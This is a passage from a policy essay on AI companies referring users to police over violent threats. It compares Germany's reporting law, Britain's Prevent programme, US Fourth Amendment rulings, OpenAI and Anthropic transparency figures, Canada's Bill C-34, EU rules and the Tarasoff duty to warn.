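Google and Meta challenged Germany's reporting duty in court before it took effect, and Twitter and TikTok followed. Google argued that it would have to give the police personal data before anyone had established that a crime had taken place. In March 2022 the administrative court in Cologne granted Google and Meta interim relief because, under EU law, an online service answers mainly to the country where it is based, which for both companies was Ireland. The court therefore did not need to settle the privacy objection. Germany dropped the duty in 2024, when the Digital Services Act, with its narrower reporting duty, replaced most of the German law.

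The large platforms never sent reports on the planned scale, so nobody knows how well the BKA would have sorted them. An intermediary protects users only if it can keep weak reports from the police, and the BKA could not do that because it is a police agency. By the time an official decided that a post was lawful, the police would already have had the post and the means to trace its author.

### Prevent

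Britain's Prevent programme deals with a question much closer to the one AI companies face, which is whether someone who has usually committed no crime might become violent. Since 2015 the law has required schools, hospitals, councils and other public bodies to consider the need to stop people being drawn into terrorism. In practice, staff report people who worry them. Police assess each report and send the more serious ones to a local panel called Channel. A council official chairs the panel, which includes health and social services. It can offer mentoring or mental health care, which the person can refuse.

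Home Office statistics show 6,922 reports in the year to March 2024, of which Channel took on 512, or 7%. The next year there were about 8,800, and Channel took on roughly one in six. The rise followed a teenager's murder of three girls at a dance class in Southport in July 2024.

Prevent's defenders can read the low share of people Channel takes on as proof that the filter works, since most people get no further than a first look, while critics read it as proof that teachers report far too many children. Amnesty International argued in 2023 that the programme discriminates against Muslims and discourages lawful speech. William Shawcross, who reviewed Prevent for the government that year, thought it broadly sound but complained that staff were using it to get help for people with mental health problems who posed no terrorist risk. These two criticisms are compatible. The share cannot settle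 the argument, because nobody knows how many of the people Channel did not take on were dangerous.

A report can also have lasting effects after police close it. London's police kept data about a boy, who was eleven when someone reported him, long after officers had concluded that there was nothing to worry about. The High Court ruled in 2020 that keeping the data was unlawful.

Prevent also misses people. Teachers reported the Southport killer, Axel Rudakubana, three times between 2019 and 2021, and each time the police closed the case without sending it to Channel. The government's review found that officers had closed it too early and put too much weight on his lack of a clear ideology. They had repeated reports from people who knew him, which is much more than a chatbot company usually has. Their focus on ideology excluded someone who was dangerous in a different way, as OpenAI's old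 requirement for evidence of planning did. Channel did accept Ali Harbi Ali, but closed his case several years before he murdered the MP David Amess in 2021.

### When a company becomes the state's agent

The Fourth Amendment creates a further difficulty for an American intermediary. If a law compels a company to search its own servers, or pressures it so strongly that the search is no longer really voluntary, the company counts as the government's agent. The search then generally needs a warrant, and without one the court may exclude the evidence. That is why the duty to report abuse material does not include a duty to look for it.

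Courts have repeatedly rejected defendants' arguments that companies search on the government's behalf. In September 2025, a federal appeals court found that the messaging app Kik had reviewed a user's account independently, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *Second Circuit Clarifies That Independent Actions Taken By ECSPs To Rout Out* (2025). Wisconsin's highest court reached the same conclusion about Google in February 2026, Courthouse News reported.

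In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an email Ackerman sent to known child sexual abuse material, and an analyst at the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) opened the email and all four images. The appeals court, in an opinion by Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, held that NCMEC was a government entity or at least acted as the government's agent, and that the analyst had searched the email without a warrant. Ackerman's conviction still stood, because the courts accepted that the analyst had acted in good faith.

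The police may repeat a private party's search without a warrant, but they need one to go further. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google reported four images because they matched ones its staff had previously identified, but no employee had opened Wilson's files. An officer opened them without a warrant, and a federal appeals court ruled that he had exceeded Google's search. A California state court had already upheld the same search in a separate prosecution of Wilson.

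Federal appeals courts are now evenly divided on whether police need a warrant to open a file that a company has reported as an exact match. The Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits require one, and the Fifth and Sixth do not. The Eleventh Circuit joined the second group in July in *United States v. Brillhart* (2026), reasoning that the officer learned nothing important from opening the file that Google had not already established. Three weeks later, the D.C. Circuit declined to take a side in *United States v. Johnson* (2026), which concerned software that also flags inexact matches. It let the evidence in because a magistrate judge had refused the detective's warrant application as unnecessary, and the detective had relied on that advice. In April, a Wisconsin defendant asked the Supreme Court to consider warrantless viewing of a company's report of this kind, according to the docket of *Gasper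 v. Wisconsin* (2026).

Defendants seldom benefit even when a court agrees that a search was unlawful. In March 2026, the Fourth Circuit found a search unlawful but still admitted the evidence that police discovered later, according to a summary by the Defender Services Office. A federal trial court in Wisconsin, however, refused to apply the good-faith exception in 2025, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Eastern District holds that investigators violated 4th Amendment* (2025).

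The rulings have changed daily practice far more than they have changed verdicts. After *Ackerman*, NCMEC stopped opening files in American cases unless the company had indicated that an employee had viewed them. An officer may now need a warrant to open a file that turns out to be a meme, which an analyst could have recognised at a glance. Grossman and colleagues heard of no case in which a judge had refused such a warrant. NCMEC also avoids giving companies written advice on what to put in a report, because it fears that defence lawyers will call it government direction. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* suggests that a different nonprofit publish the advice.

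These rulings should cause less trouble for AI companies' referrals about violence, because a person normally reads the conversation before the company refers it, and the police can then read what that person read. If the company sent the user's entire history but its reviewer had read only one conversation, some courts would probably require a warrant before the police could read the rest. The safest way to give the police the full context is for the reviewer to read all of it first.

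Government influence over the criteria is a bigger risk. OpenAI agreed to work on its criteria with Canadian ministers, and if American officials obtained the same promise, a defendant could argue that the company was searching on their behalf. The company could answer that it had its own reasons to search, which is most convincing for threats against its own staff. An outside body that only checks whether a referral was justified doesn't direct any search, so it should carry less of this risk than one that tells companies what to look for.

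### What a legal duty sends to the filter

Existing intermediaries are good at tasks they can do by checking records, such as recognising a known image, finding the right police force and noticing that several reports concern one person. Recognising known images is the most powerful of these tools, but an intermediary for AI companies couldn't use it for threats, which have no fingerprint to match. It could still connect reports about a user whom OpenAI had banned and who was now writing similar things to Claude, if he had given both companies matching details. It could also send someone to a crisis team instead of the police, as Channel does. OpenAI makes few enough referrals for the intermediary's staff to read each conversation properly, though they would have to work nights and weekends to avoid delaying an urgent one.

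A legal duty to report, like the one now being debated in Canada, would change that workload. In 2024 Congress required companies to also report the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking to the CyberTipline. The following year, reports of enticement rose by 158% and reports of trafficking by 323%. NCMEC believes the law is exposing crimes that were already happening, which is probably partly true, but it doesn't publish the share of the new reports that proved sound. Laws can also reduce the number of reports. When EU privacy rules stopped companies scanning for abuse material in December 2020, reports about EU countries fell by about 58%, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*.

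More reports can mean that the police find fewer dangerous people. Suppose that *N* reports arrive, that *D* of them concern somebody dangerous, and that the police can investigate only *K*. If the reports look alike, as the Stanford researchers found, then on average

dangerous people found = *K* × *D* / *N*

If a new duty doubles the number of reports (*N*) and raises the number of dangerous people reported (*D*) by a tenth, police who can investigate only as many reports as before will find 45% fewer dangerous people. An intermediary can prevent this only if it can tell which reports are likely to involve dangerous people and the law allows it to hold others back. NCMEC often cannot identify those reports, and the law does not allow it to hold any back.

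A duty to report also applies only to what a company knows. In 2023 Facebook sent the CyberTipline 17.8 million reports and Apple sent 267, although many of Apple's products store what users upload. The difference probably reflects how hard each company looked much more than how much there was to find. An AI company facing penalties for failing to report threats could likewise set its software to flag fewer conversations for staff to read. An intermediary would then receive fewer reports and could not tell why, because it sees only the conversations that companies send.

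## Published figures and what they reveal

OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish figures on government demands for user data, but almost nothing about the users they report on their own initiative. Figures on how many conversations a company flagged, and how many its staff read, would help an intermediary work out why it was receiving fewer reports.

### Government requests to OpenAI

OpenAI counts requests for user data in six-month periods. For the second halves of 2024 and 2025, it also reported how many requests led it to disclose data. For the first half of 2026, it lists only the number of requests.

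| Type of request | Jul–Dec 2024 | Jul–Dec 2025 | Jan–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| – led to disclosure | 43 (75%) | 146 (65%) | not given |
| Content | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| – led to disclosure | 10 (77%) | 62 (83%) | not given |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |
| – led to disclosure | 1 (100%) | 1 (10%) | not given |

Government requests to OpenAI rose from 71 to 309 in a year, then to 794 in the next six months, and they could go much higher. Meta received 323,846 government requests in the first half of 2024, or roughly 100 per million of the approximately 3.3 billion people who used its apps every day. If ChatGPT has around 900 million users, OpenAI received less than one per million. At Meta's rate, it would receive about 90,000 every six months.

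Like judges' approval rates, the disclosure rates do not show how closely requests were scrutinised. OpenAI may have complied with 83% of content requests because the warrants were sound or because it seldom objects. It gives no reasons for not fulfilling the other 13, which may have been defective or named accounts that did not exist.

The most surprising figure is that OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of ten emergency requests. Apple and Meta complied with most of theirs, and the gap is too wide to be chance even with only ten cases. OpenAI may have been strict, some requests may have been forged, or officers may not have explained the emergency as OpenAI's policy requires. But the figure would be the same if OpenAI had turned away officers who were trying to save somebody. A count of refusals by reason would help distinguish these explanations, and is more important now that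 emergency requests have nearly tripled.

The table leaves out national security demands and civil demands. US law lets companies report national security demands only in broad bands, so OpenAI gives "0-249" for the second half of 2025. The true number could be zero or nearly as many as all its other requests combined. Twitter spent almost a decade in court trying to publish exact numbers, and a federal appeals court ruled against it in 2023. Civil demands are left out because OpenAI (2026) handles subpoenas from private litigants under a separate procedure. In one civil case, a copyright suit by The New York Times and other publishers, a court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

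### Anthropic and the larger companies

Anthropic receives far fewer requests. In the second half of 2025, it received 20 non-content requests and disclosed data in response to seven (35%). It complied with both content requests it received, and it had no emergency requests. It also reported seven preservation requests, covering 29 accounts. In these, an agency asks the company to keep an account's data while the agency seeks a warrant, so more demands for content were probably coming.

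Even these two companies' figures aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic counts the accounts covered by requests, while OpenAI counts the accounts whose data it disclosed.

Google, Meta and Microsoft have published such figures for over a decade, and they receive requests on a different scale. Google has received more than 200,000 requests in a typical half-year since 2023 and discloses some data in about four fifths of cases. Meta discloses some data in about three quarters of cases, and Microsoft receives more than 20,000 requests in a typical half-year. None of the three appears to report requests for its chatbot separately from those for its other products. A warrant for someone's Gemini conversations would therefore be counted with warrants for Gmail, and outsiders cannot tell from the figures how often police request Gemini conversations.

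Smaller companies sometimes publish more. *Government information requests* from Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, breaks down European requests by country and type of content, gives the median response time, and describes individual requests. The European figures follow the Digital Services Act, which also requires companies to publish indicators of their automated moderation's error rate. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) use the Act's standard templates, but they cover only the features that fall under the Act. Anthropic's includes, for instance, the blocking of links to illegal pages in search results. The Act does not require companies to count the suspected crimes they report to the police.

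### More than 200 referrals

The request figures exclude referrals, which companies make without being asked. Anthropic could truthfully list no emergency requests and two content requests for a period in which it had reported dozens of users to the police. The table would then be an incomplete account of what the authorities saw, and readers couldn't tell from it how much was missing.

The only published figure is OpenAI's "over 200" referrals for the third quarter of 2026. Rijo notes that OpenAI did not name the countries or agencies that received them, distinguish threats against particular people from broader plots, or give the number of users or conversations involved. It also gave no count for any earlier quarter, so the figure doesn't show whether referrals rose. An increase from 190 in the second quarter would be a small change, but an increase from 20 would mean that either OpenAI's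 new threshold is far looser in practice or its users have become much more alarming.

OpenAI received 146 content requests in the first six months of 2026 and made more than 200 referrals in the following three. Unless content requests have jumped since June, OpenAI now volunteers information about its users more often than governments demand to read their conversations. Most of the published detail is therefore about content requests, which are probably the less common of the two. Police who receive a referral may also come back with a warrant for the rest of the account, so some of the growth in content requests could be the result of OpenAI's own reports.

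OpenAI can produce exact counts when regulations require them. California sets reporting rules for businesses that hold data on millions of people, and OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) follows them. It lists 1,633,986 requests from users worldwide for a copy of their data in 2024, of which the company denied 534.

Anthropic (2026) publishes figures for bans, appeals and reports of child abuse material on its transparency page, but none for referrals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes spies, fraudsters and hackers who used Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, and says the company shared intelligence with the authorities "where appropriate". Its overview doesn't give the number of cases passed on. Companies could differ on whether to count such disclosures as referrals in a future total.

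Anthropic's figures on account bans show why a baseline is useful. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic (2026) closed 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. In the next six months, bans and appeals both grew nearly eightfold, but reversals grew about 25-fold, to 42,000. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 3% to 11%. The company may have banned people more carelessly or read appeals more generously, and the figures don't show which. But someone who saw only the later figures would not know that the success rate had risen.

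### The Community Safety Report

OpenAI announced on 30 October that it would publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. According to Rijo, it will explain how OpenAI trains its systems to detect and respond to violence, and will include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data". OpenAI has not committed to any particular metric, so the report could leave out the number of referrals.

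The only figure already public, "over 200" for the third quarter, falls within this period. If the report gives a total for the half-year, readers can subtract that figure and compare two quarters for the first time, though only roughly, because the figure is rounded.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation in which a user seems fixated on hurting somebody, and that OpenAI may pause the user's account if this happens several times. These steps, which stop short of calling the police, could reduce referrals by calming people down or by ending conversations before they contained enough to meet the threshold for referral. Figures for chats ended, accounts paused and referrals made from those accounts would give some idea of which happens more.

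The examples may turn out to be more useful than the data. Readers can't infer OpenAI's threshold for referring a conversation from a count, but they could learn a lot about it from two similar conversations, one that OpenAI referred and one that it closed. The examples will only serve as advertising if OpenAI picks just its clearest successes.

### Three developers' published policies

Outside researchers have begun to examine what companies publish about violence. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a research professor at George Washington University, and Michael Moreno, a former researcher there, studied the websites of Anthropic, Baidu and Meta for *AI Accomplices? How Three Chatbot Developers Approach Violent Content*. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published the paper on 23 November 2026. According to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic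 Can*, they looked for the chain of decisions that leads from a flagged message to a call to the police, which Brinsa could not find in Anthropic's policies.

*Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2026) argues that accountability inside these firms is spread among executives and system designers. If so, part of the problem may be that nobody inside a company is responsible for the whole process, and nobody has compiled the figures.

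Figures from Meta, Baidu and Anthropic would be hard to compare even if all three companies published everything. Meta has released models that people run on their own computers, and it never sees those conversations, so its figures could cover only its own services. Chinese rules from 2023 require providers such as Baidu to tell the authorities about users who break the law. Baidu's total would therefore mostly reflect how it interprets that duty, while Anthropic's would reflect disclosures it chose to make.

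A company's website shows only what the company has chosen to publish. Anthropic may have detailed internal rules that a study of its website would miss, but such a study is still a fair test of what an outsider can check.

### Whether publishing figures changes anything

Evidence from other fields is mixed. Since 2010, publicly traded American mining companies have had to include their safety records in their financial reports. In a 2017 study, Hans Christensen and colleagues compared these companies' mines with other mines and found that safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%. The records were already public on a government website, so the improvement seems to have come from putting them in front of investors who could act on them.

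In a well-known 2003 study, Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that Los Angeles restaurants became cleaner, and fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning, after the county made restaurants display hygiene grades. Daniel Ho and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2019 and found that the apparent health benefit was largely due to a salmonella outbreak in southern California, which had raised hospital admissions before the grades were introduced.

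Publishing figures can also do harm. After New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgeons in the 1990s, David Dranove and colleagues found that doctors responded partly by choosing healthier patients, and that sicker patients did worse. An AI company judged by the share of its referrals that end in arrest could similarly improve its score by referring only people who had already bought a gun and named a victim. It would make fewer wrongful referrals but miss more cases it should have referred, and only the first change would be visible in the published figure.

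Companies can also meet a reporting duty with numbers that mean little. From 2018, a German law required social networks to publish how many complaints they received about illegal content. The same law later required them to report posts to the police. In the first half of 2018, Twitter and YouTube each reported more than 200,000 complaints, while Facebook reported 1,704 because it counted only those made through a special form that users had trouble finding. In 2019, the authorities fined Facebook €2 million for an incomplete report.

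The EU's more detailed reporting system has had similar trouble. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to send the Commission a record of each moderation decision, with reasons, for a public database. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci examined 353 million records that eight large platforms submitted in the first 100 days. The platforms filled in the forms differently and often left optional fields blank, and a noticeable share of the records was inconsistent, especially those from X. But the researchers could find these faults because they had individual records to check against the platforms' own reports, which they couldn't have done with only a total such as "over 200".

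The effect of published figures also depends on who reads them. The mining data reached investors who wanted safer mines, but the best-organised readers of referral figures so far want more referrals. On 3 December, 21 American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies, asking them to have people review high-risk conversations about guns and refer serious threats to police or mental health crisis teams, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). They also asked the companies to publish their firearm policies in one place and audit them. People who have had a needless police visit have no such organisation, so publishing only how often a company acted will probably push the company to act more often.

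### The counts an outsider would need

An outsider can estimate the two kinds of error only if somebody independent rereads some of the decisions. Suppose that a company makes 400 referrals in six months and closes 20,000 cases. The reviewer rereads all 400 referrals and finds 100 wrongful, or 25%. Closed cases are too numerous to reread in full, so the reviewer takes a random sample of *n* and finds *m* that the company should have referred. With *C* closed cases in total,

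estimated missed referrals = *C* × *m* / *n*

If the reviewer finds two missed referrals in a sample of 1,000, the estimated total is 40. Adding the 300 sound referrals gives 340 users who should have been referred, of whom the company missed about 12%. Because the sample is small, the true number of missed referrals could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 145, or between 2% and about a third of the users who should have been referred. The company should therefore publish the sample size with the result.

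This method can't find dangerous users whom the software never flagged. To find them, strangers would have to read a large random sample of ordinary private conversations, which would be a serious intrusion. Instead, professional threat assessors could write fictional conversations. Companies could then run these through the software and publish the share it flags.

Reporting a single referral in a small country could identify the person, so companies would need to group small numbers together or publish them later. Publishing how many conversations the software flags wouldn't help an attacker much in avoiding detection.

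| Count, for each six months | What it helps to estimate | Published by OpenAI or Anthropic? |
|---|---|---|
| Users, and conversations that software flagged for violence | How common flags are, and whether the company is looking less hard | No |
| Share of invented test threats that the software flagged | Threats missed before any person reads them | No |
| Flagged conversations that staff read | Both errors | No |
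| Closed cases, and how many ended in a ban | Missed referrals | No; Anthropic gives bans for all reasons together |
| Referrals, by country, agency and type of threat | Wrongful referrals | OpenAI gives "over 200" for one quarter |
| Date of each change to the referral threshold | Whether a rise reflects the rule or the users | Wording only, from OpenAI |
| Time from flag to referral | Referrals made too late | No |
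| Referrals that included the whole conversation, or only extracts | Disclosure of too much or too little | No |
| What the police did: nothing, a visit, an arrest, a charge | Wrongful referrals, roughly | No |
| Referrals that an independent reader reread, and how many were wrongful | Wrongful referrals | No |
| Closed cases that an independent reader reread, and how many were missed referrals | Missed referrals | No |
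| Attackers whose accounts the company had earlier flagged | Missed referrals, at the least | No; Tumbler Ridge is known from the investigation |

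## Regulators and courts

Canada's Parliament is considering a bill that would make AI companies publish some of these counts. Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, had its first reading on 10 June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Most of it concerns children and social media, but it would also set rules for chatbots and create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, to enforce them.

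### What Bill C-34 asks of a chatbot

Under section 51 of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a chatbot must immediately break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service if the user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The service must suit the situation, be available at that moment and let the user talk to a person.

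Section 51 of the bill doesn't require the company to tell the police. It only refers the user to a crisis service, and the user can ignore the advice. Hannaford (2026) instead reads the section as sending the conversation to the crisis service, and asks whether the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) might count as one. Hannaford was writing for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Calgary group that wants Parliament to reject the bill.

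Under section 17, the Commission must issue guidelines on when a company "should notify" the RCMP, what information to send and how. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone killing or seriously injuring another person. This test is much looser than OpenAI's "imminent and credible risk". It doesn't require imminence, and Canadian courts treat reasonable suspicion as easier to establish than reasonable belief. The OpenAI reviewers who wanted to report the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025 would have had an easier case to make under this test.

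A company could ignore the guidelines without breaking the law, so Section 52 may matter more in the long run. It requires companies to take any measures that future regulations prescribe for users who express an intention to harm themselves or others, and its wording looks broad enough to allow a rule that companies must call the police.

The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* promises that companies would not have to monitor proactively for all harmful content. This assurance is weaker for chatbots. The bill defines "harmful content" as seven categories, such as content that incites violence, and a user's own suicidal thoughts fit none of them. As Hannaford points out, software can't reliably catch messages expressing such thoughts without checking every message. The bill also exempts private messages on social media from its duties, but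 not chatbot conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic already scan conversations, so the rule would change less for them than for a company that doesn't.

### What the Commission could see

Every regulated chatbot company would have to give the Commission a digital safety plan. The plan would have to describe the company's criteria for notifying the police, "if any", and state how many notifications it made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. The company would have to publish the plan, leaving out the circumstances and anything else about notifications that could prejudice an investigation. Canadians would normally see the number of notifications and the names of the agencies, which is more than any AI company publishes now. The plan would not have to cover closed cases, although regulations could add them.

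The Commission can summon witnesses to testify under oath, and its inspectors can demand any document they consider necessary for checking compliance. Inspectors need a warrant only to enter a place without consent, and connecting remotely to a company's computers counts as entry. Breaking the law or misleading an inspector can cost a company up to C$10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever is greater, and each further day counts as a separate violation. Defying an order is an offence punishable by a fine of up to C$20 million or 5% of revenue.

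These powers might reach closed cases indirectly. An inspector checking whether a chatbot had interrupted violent conversations, as section 51 requires, would have good reason to ask for the conversations that the software had flagged, including those that staff then closed. The inspector might find one that the guidelines covered but the company never reported. The Commission could not penalise the company for not reporting it, but it would know about the case. Companies must keep the records needed to check whether they are meeting their legal duties, but reporting a user isn't one of those duties, so they may not have to keep a reviewer's reasons for closing a case.

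The bill gives employees a better way to raise concerns than it gives users. An employee can write to the Commission about the company's compliance and ask it to keep their identity confidential. This option might have appealed to the OpenAI reviewers whose colleagues overruled them. A user whom the company had wrongly reported could also write to the Commission, but it would not have to investigate. The formal complaints procedure covers only sexual images of children and intimate images on social media. Outside researchers would get little relevant data, because the data they can request excludes chatbot conversations and the circumstances of police notifications.

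Cabinet would appoint the Commission's three to five members. According to Schuler in *OpenMedia to CHPC*, the digital rights group OpenMedia told a parliamentary committee in November that the Commission would be less structurally independent than Canada's Privacy Commissioner. The group also wants companies to assess how their safety measures affect privacy and expression, and wants the Commission to do the same in writing. For referrals to police, this would mean explaining why a given threshold was worth the unnecessary police visits.

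### Whether the bill would produce more referrals

Hannaford expects that heavy penalties and unclear duties will make companies "retain more, monitor more, disclose more". An article in The Epoch Times about the bill's AI provisions predicts that companies will read the rule about disclosing their criteria as encouragement to send personal chats to the police.

I think both overstate the legal pressure but are probably right about its direction. Companies face no penalty for deciding not to call the police. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), this part of the bill would make companies' policies and statistics public without requiring them to act on an incident. But after an attack, lawyers and journalists would compare the company's silence with the official guidelines, and a court might treat the guidelines as evidence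 of what a careful company would have done.

Before the government introduced the bill, the law professor Michael Geist argued for a law centred on transparency, and wanted companies to disclose their full safety policies and how they enforce them. His *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI Chatbots* compares a chat to a private message, since normally only the user and the provider see the chat. The previous bill on online harms had excluded private messages and proactive searches. Those safeguards followed an outcry over a 2021 government proposal for monitoring and rapid reports to the police, which critics said would lead to over-reporting.

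On referrals, Bill C-34 is closer to Geist's proposal than he had reason to expect. In his testimony of 1 December, *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026), Geist found "much to support", including the duty to act responsibly. He objected to the ban on social media accounts for under-16s, the treatment of hate speech, and the 50 key decisions that the bill leaves to cabinet and to a Commission that doesn't exist yet. One of those decisions is how many users a chatbot needs before the rules apply, so it isn't certain which chatbots they would cover. Supporters also see gaps. In The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step' but safety advocates say more* (2026), Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada calls the bill an important first step whose effect depends on the details.

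The government must publish a statement on how each of its bills affects the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The Canadian Department of Justice published the statement for this bill, *Bill C-34* (2026), on 19 October. It lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights at stake. Under that protection, a law may intrude on privacy no more than is reasonably necessary. Geist (2026), in *Making the Case Against Its Own Bill*, calls the statement weak, but his criticism concerns the ban for under-16s.

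Hannaford applies the Charter to referrals, arguing that they could give police private conversations they would otherwise need a judge's approval to obtain. He cites a 2014 Supreme Court ruling that police need a warrant to get a subscriber's identity from an internet provider, even one willing to hand it over. In that case the police had requested the information, whereas a company making a referral volunteers it. *R. v. Cole* (2012) may be more useful to a defendant. The court held that police needed a warrant to examine a teacher's laptop, even though the school had lawfully searched it and given it to them. Canadian police who receive a whole conversation may therefore be less free to read it than American police, who can generally repeat a search that a company has already made.

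None of this will happen soon. On 23 October the bill was still awaiting second-reading debate (Griffin, *'Waiting too long'*, 2026). By 5 December the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). The government has a majority, so the bill will probably pass the House. It then needs the Senate's approval, and the Commission needs members, an office and regulations, which it must publish in draft for comment, according to the law firm Torys (*Bill C-34*, 2026). DLA Piper thinks it may be years before the whole law is in force.

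### Europe's duty to report

The European Union's binding duty to report is in Article 18 of the Digital Services Act. It applies whether the suspected crime has happened, is happening or is likely to happen, and the hosting service must give the authorities all the relevant information it has. A service that can't tell which member state is concerned can report to the authorities where it is based or to Europol.

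Article 18 sets a low threshold, since suspicion is enough and the crime need not be imminent. A user's plan need not be a crime in itself if it makes one likely. If Article 18 covers ordinary chats, OpenAI's published test is too strict for Europe, and the company may be breaking the law when it does not report a threat that is credible but not imminent.

Whether the Act's hosting rules cover AI companies depends on what counts as hosting, which the Act defines as storing information that users provide, at their request. A saved chat history fits this definition fairly well, since the user typed the prompts and expects to find them again later. The counter-argument is that people use a chatbot to get answers, storage is incidental, and the company's own model generates half of the stored text. The question seems to remain open. Shared links to conversations, which other people can read,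 look much more like hosting than private chats do.

The Act doesn't require companies to look for crimes. It bans general monitoring obligations, and its preamble adds that it gives no legal basis for profiling users to find offences. A company that scans conversations must justify the scanning under data protection law.

### Data protection authorities

Data protection authorities can penalize a company for wrongly reporting a user to the police, but not for failing to report one. Sending a conversation to the police is a use of personal data, so under the GDPR an authority can demand the file, rule that the company had no legal ground for sending it, and impose a fine of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. The GDPR doesn't require companies to report dangerous users, so staying silent would not breach it. This gives companies a reason not to report, while Article 18 of the Digital Services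 Act requires hosting services to report suspected crimes that threaten life or safety.

No data protection authority appears to have investigated an AI company's referrals. Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, the best-known European penalty against the company, but that case concerned training data, transparency and age checks. OpenAI contested the fine.

Data protection law has restrained a similar practice without any fine. When Facebook began alerting emergency services about users at risk of suicide, it left out the European Union because of the GDPR. The version it introduced there in 2020 could make worrying posts less visible but did not include the human review that led to emergency calls elsewhere. The law may have prevented needless police visits or led to avoidable deaths, but nobody seems to have measured either effect.

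Canada's current privacy law lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, but the company must then notify the person whose information it disclosed, in writing and without delay. A separate exception lets a company volunteer information to the authorities if it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone is about to break the law. That exception does not require notice, so a company that did not want to tell the person would presumably rely on it.

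Enforcement of that law may soon move to a new regulator. A companion bill would, according to its title in the Canadian Department of Justice's *Bill C-36* (2026), create a new Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, and CFJC Today reports that responsibility for companies' handling of data would move from the Privacy Commissioner to the new regulator. Global News' *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work* describes one body overseeing both online safety and privacy. That body could consider wrongful and missed referrals together, which no existing regulator does. But it would also judge whether companies had disclosed too much after issuing the guidelines on when to disclose. Bill C-34 requires the Commission to consult the Privacy Commissioner on those guidelines and to explain why it rejects any advice, though that check would be weaker if the Privacy Commissioner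 no longer supervised companies.

### American proposals

Members of the US Congress have repeatedly proposed extending companies' duty to report child abuse material so that it also covers other crimes. In 2015 senators Dianne Feinstein and Richard Burr introduced a bill to make technology companies report "terrorist activity". Critics said the term was so vague that companies would report anything close to it, and the bill failed.

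The See Something, Say Something Online Act, which Joe Manchin and John Cornyn introduced in 2020 and again later, would have required companies to send the Justice Department reports of suspicious messages that pointed to violent crime, terrorism or serious drug offences, without telling the user. A company that failed to do so would have lost its legal immunity for what users post. A Senate committee approved the Cooper Davis Act, on drug sales, in 2023, but it did not become law. Both bills raised fears of over-reporting.

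State chatbot laws have so far been less strict. New York and California require companies that run companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. From July 2027, California will also collect annual counts of those referrals. Both states' laws resemble section 51 of the Canadian bill, and neither requires companies to notify the police.

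### Tarasoff and the claims after Tumbler Ridge

After somebody has been hurt, courts can review a company's failure to report a user to the authorities. The claimant in a lawsuit can usually obtain the company's documents, which might include the user's conversations, the reviewers' notes and records of any disagreement among staff. No inspector or auditor currently sees these documents.

The family of a girl injured at Tumbler Ridge has sued OpenAI, and no court appears to have decided yet whether the company owed her a legal duty. People generally have no duty to protect strangers from someone else's violence, so such a claim needs an exception. The exception lawyers mention most often comes from California.

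In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told his psychologist at the university hospital that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They questioned Poddar, thought him rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later. The California Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger to another person must take reasonable care to protect that person.

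In Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), a psychologist had reported a patient's threat to campus police, but the patient later killed the woman he had threatened. The California Supreme Court held that protecting the victim might take more than telling the police, such as warning her directly. AI companies rarely discuss warning potential victims, although they may know the name of the person a user is threatening.

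Later law narrowed the duty. In 1980 the same court ruled that a county had no duty to warn when a young offender had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood and killed one after his release. A California statute now limits therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim, and a therapist who makes reasonable efforts to warn both the victim and the police is not liable. The statute would not cover a user who writes for months about violence without naming a target.

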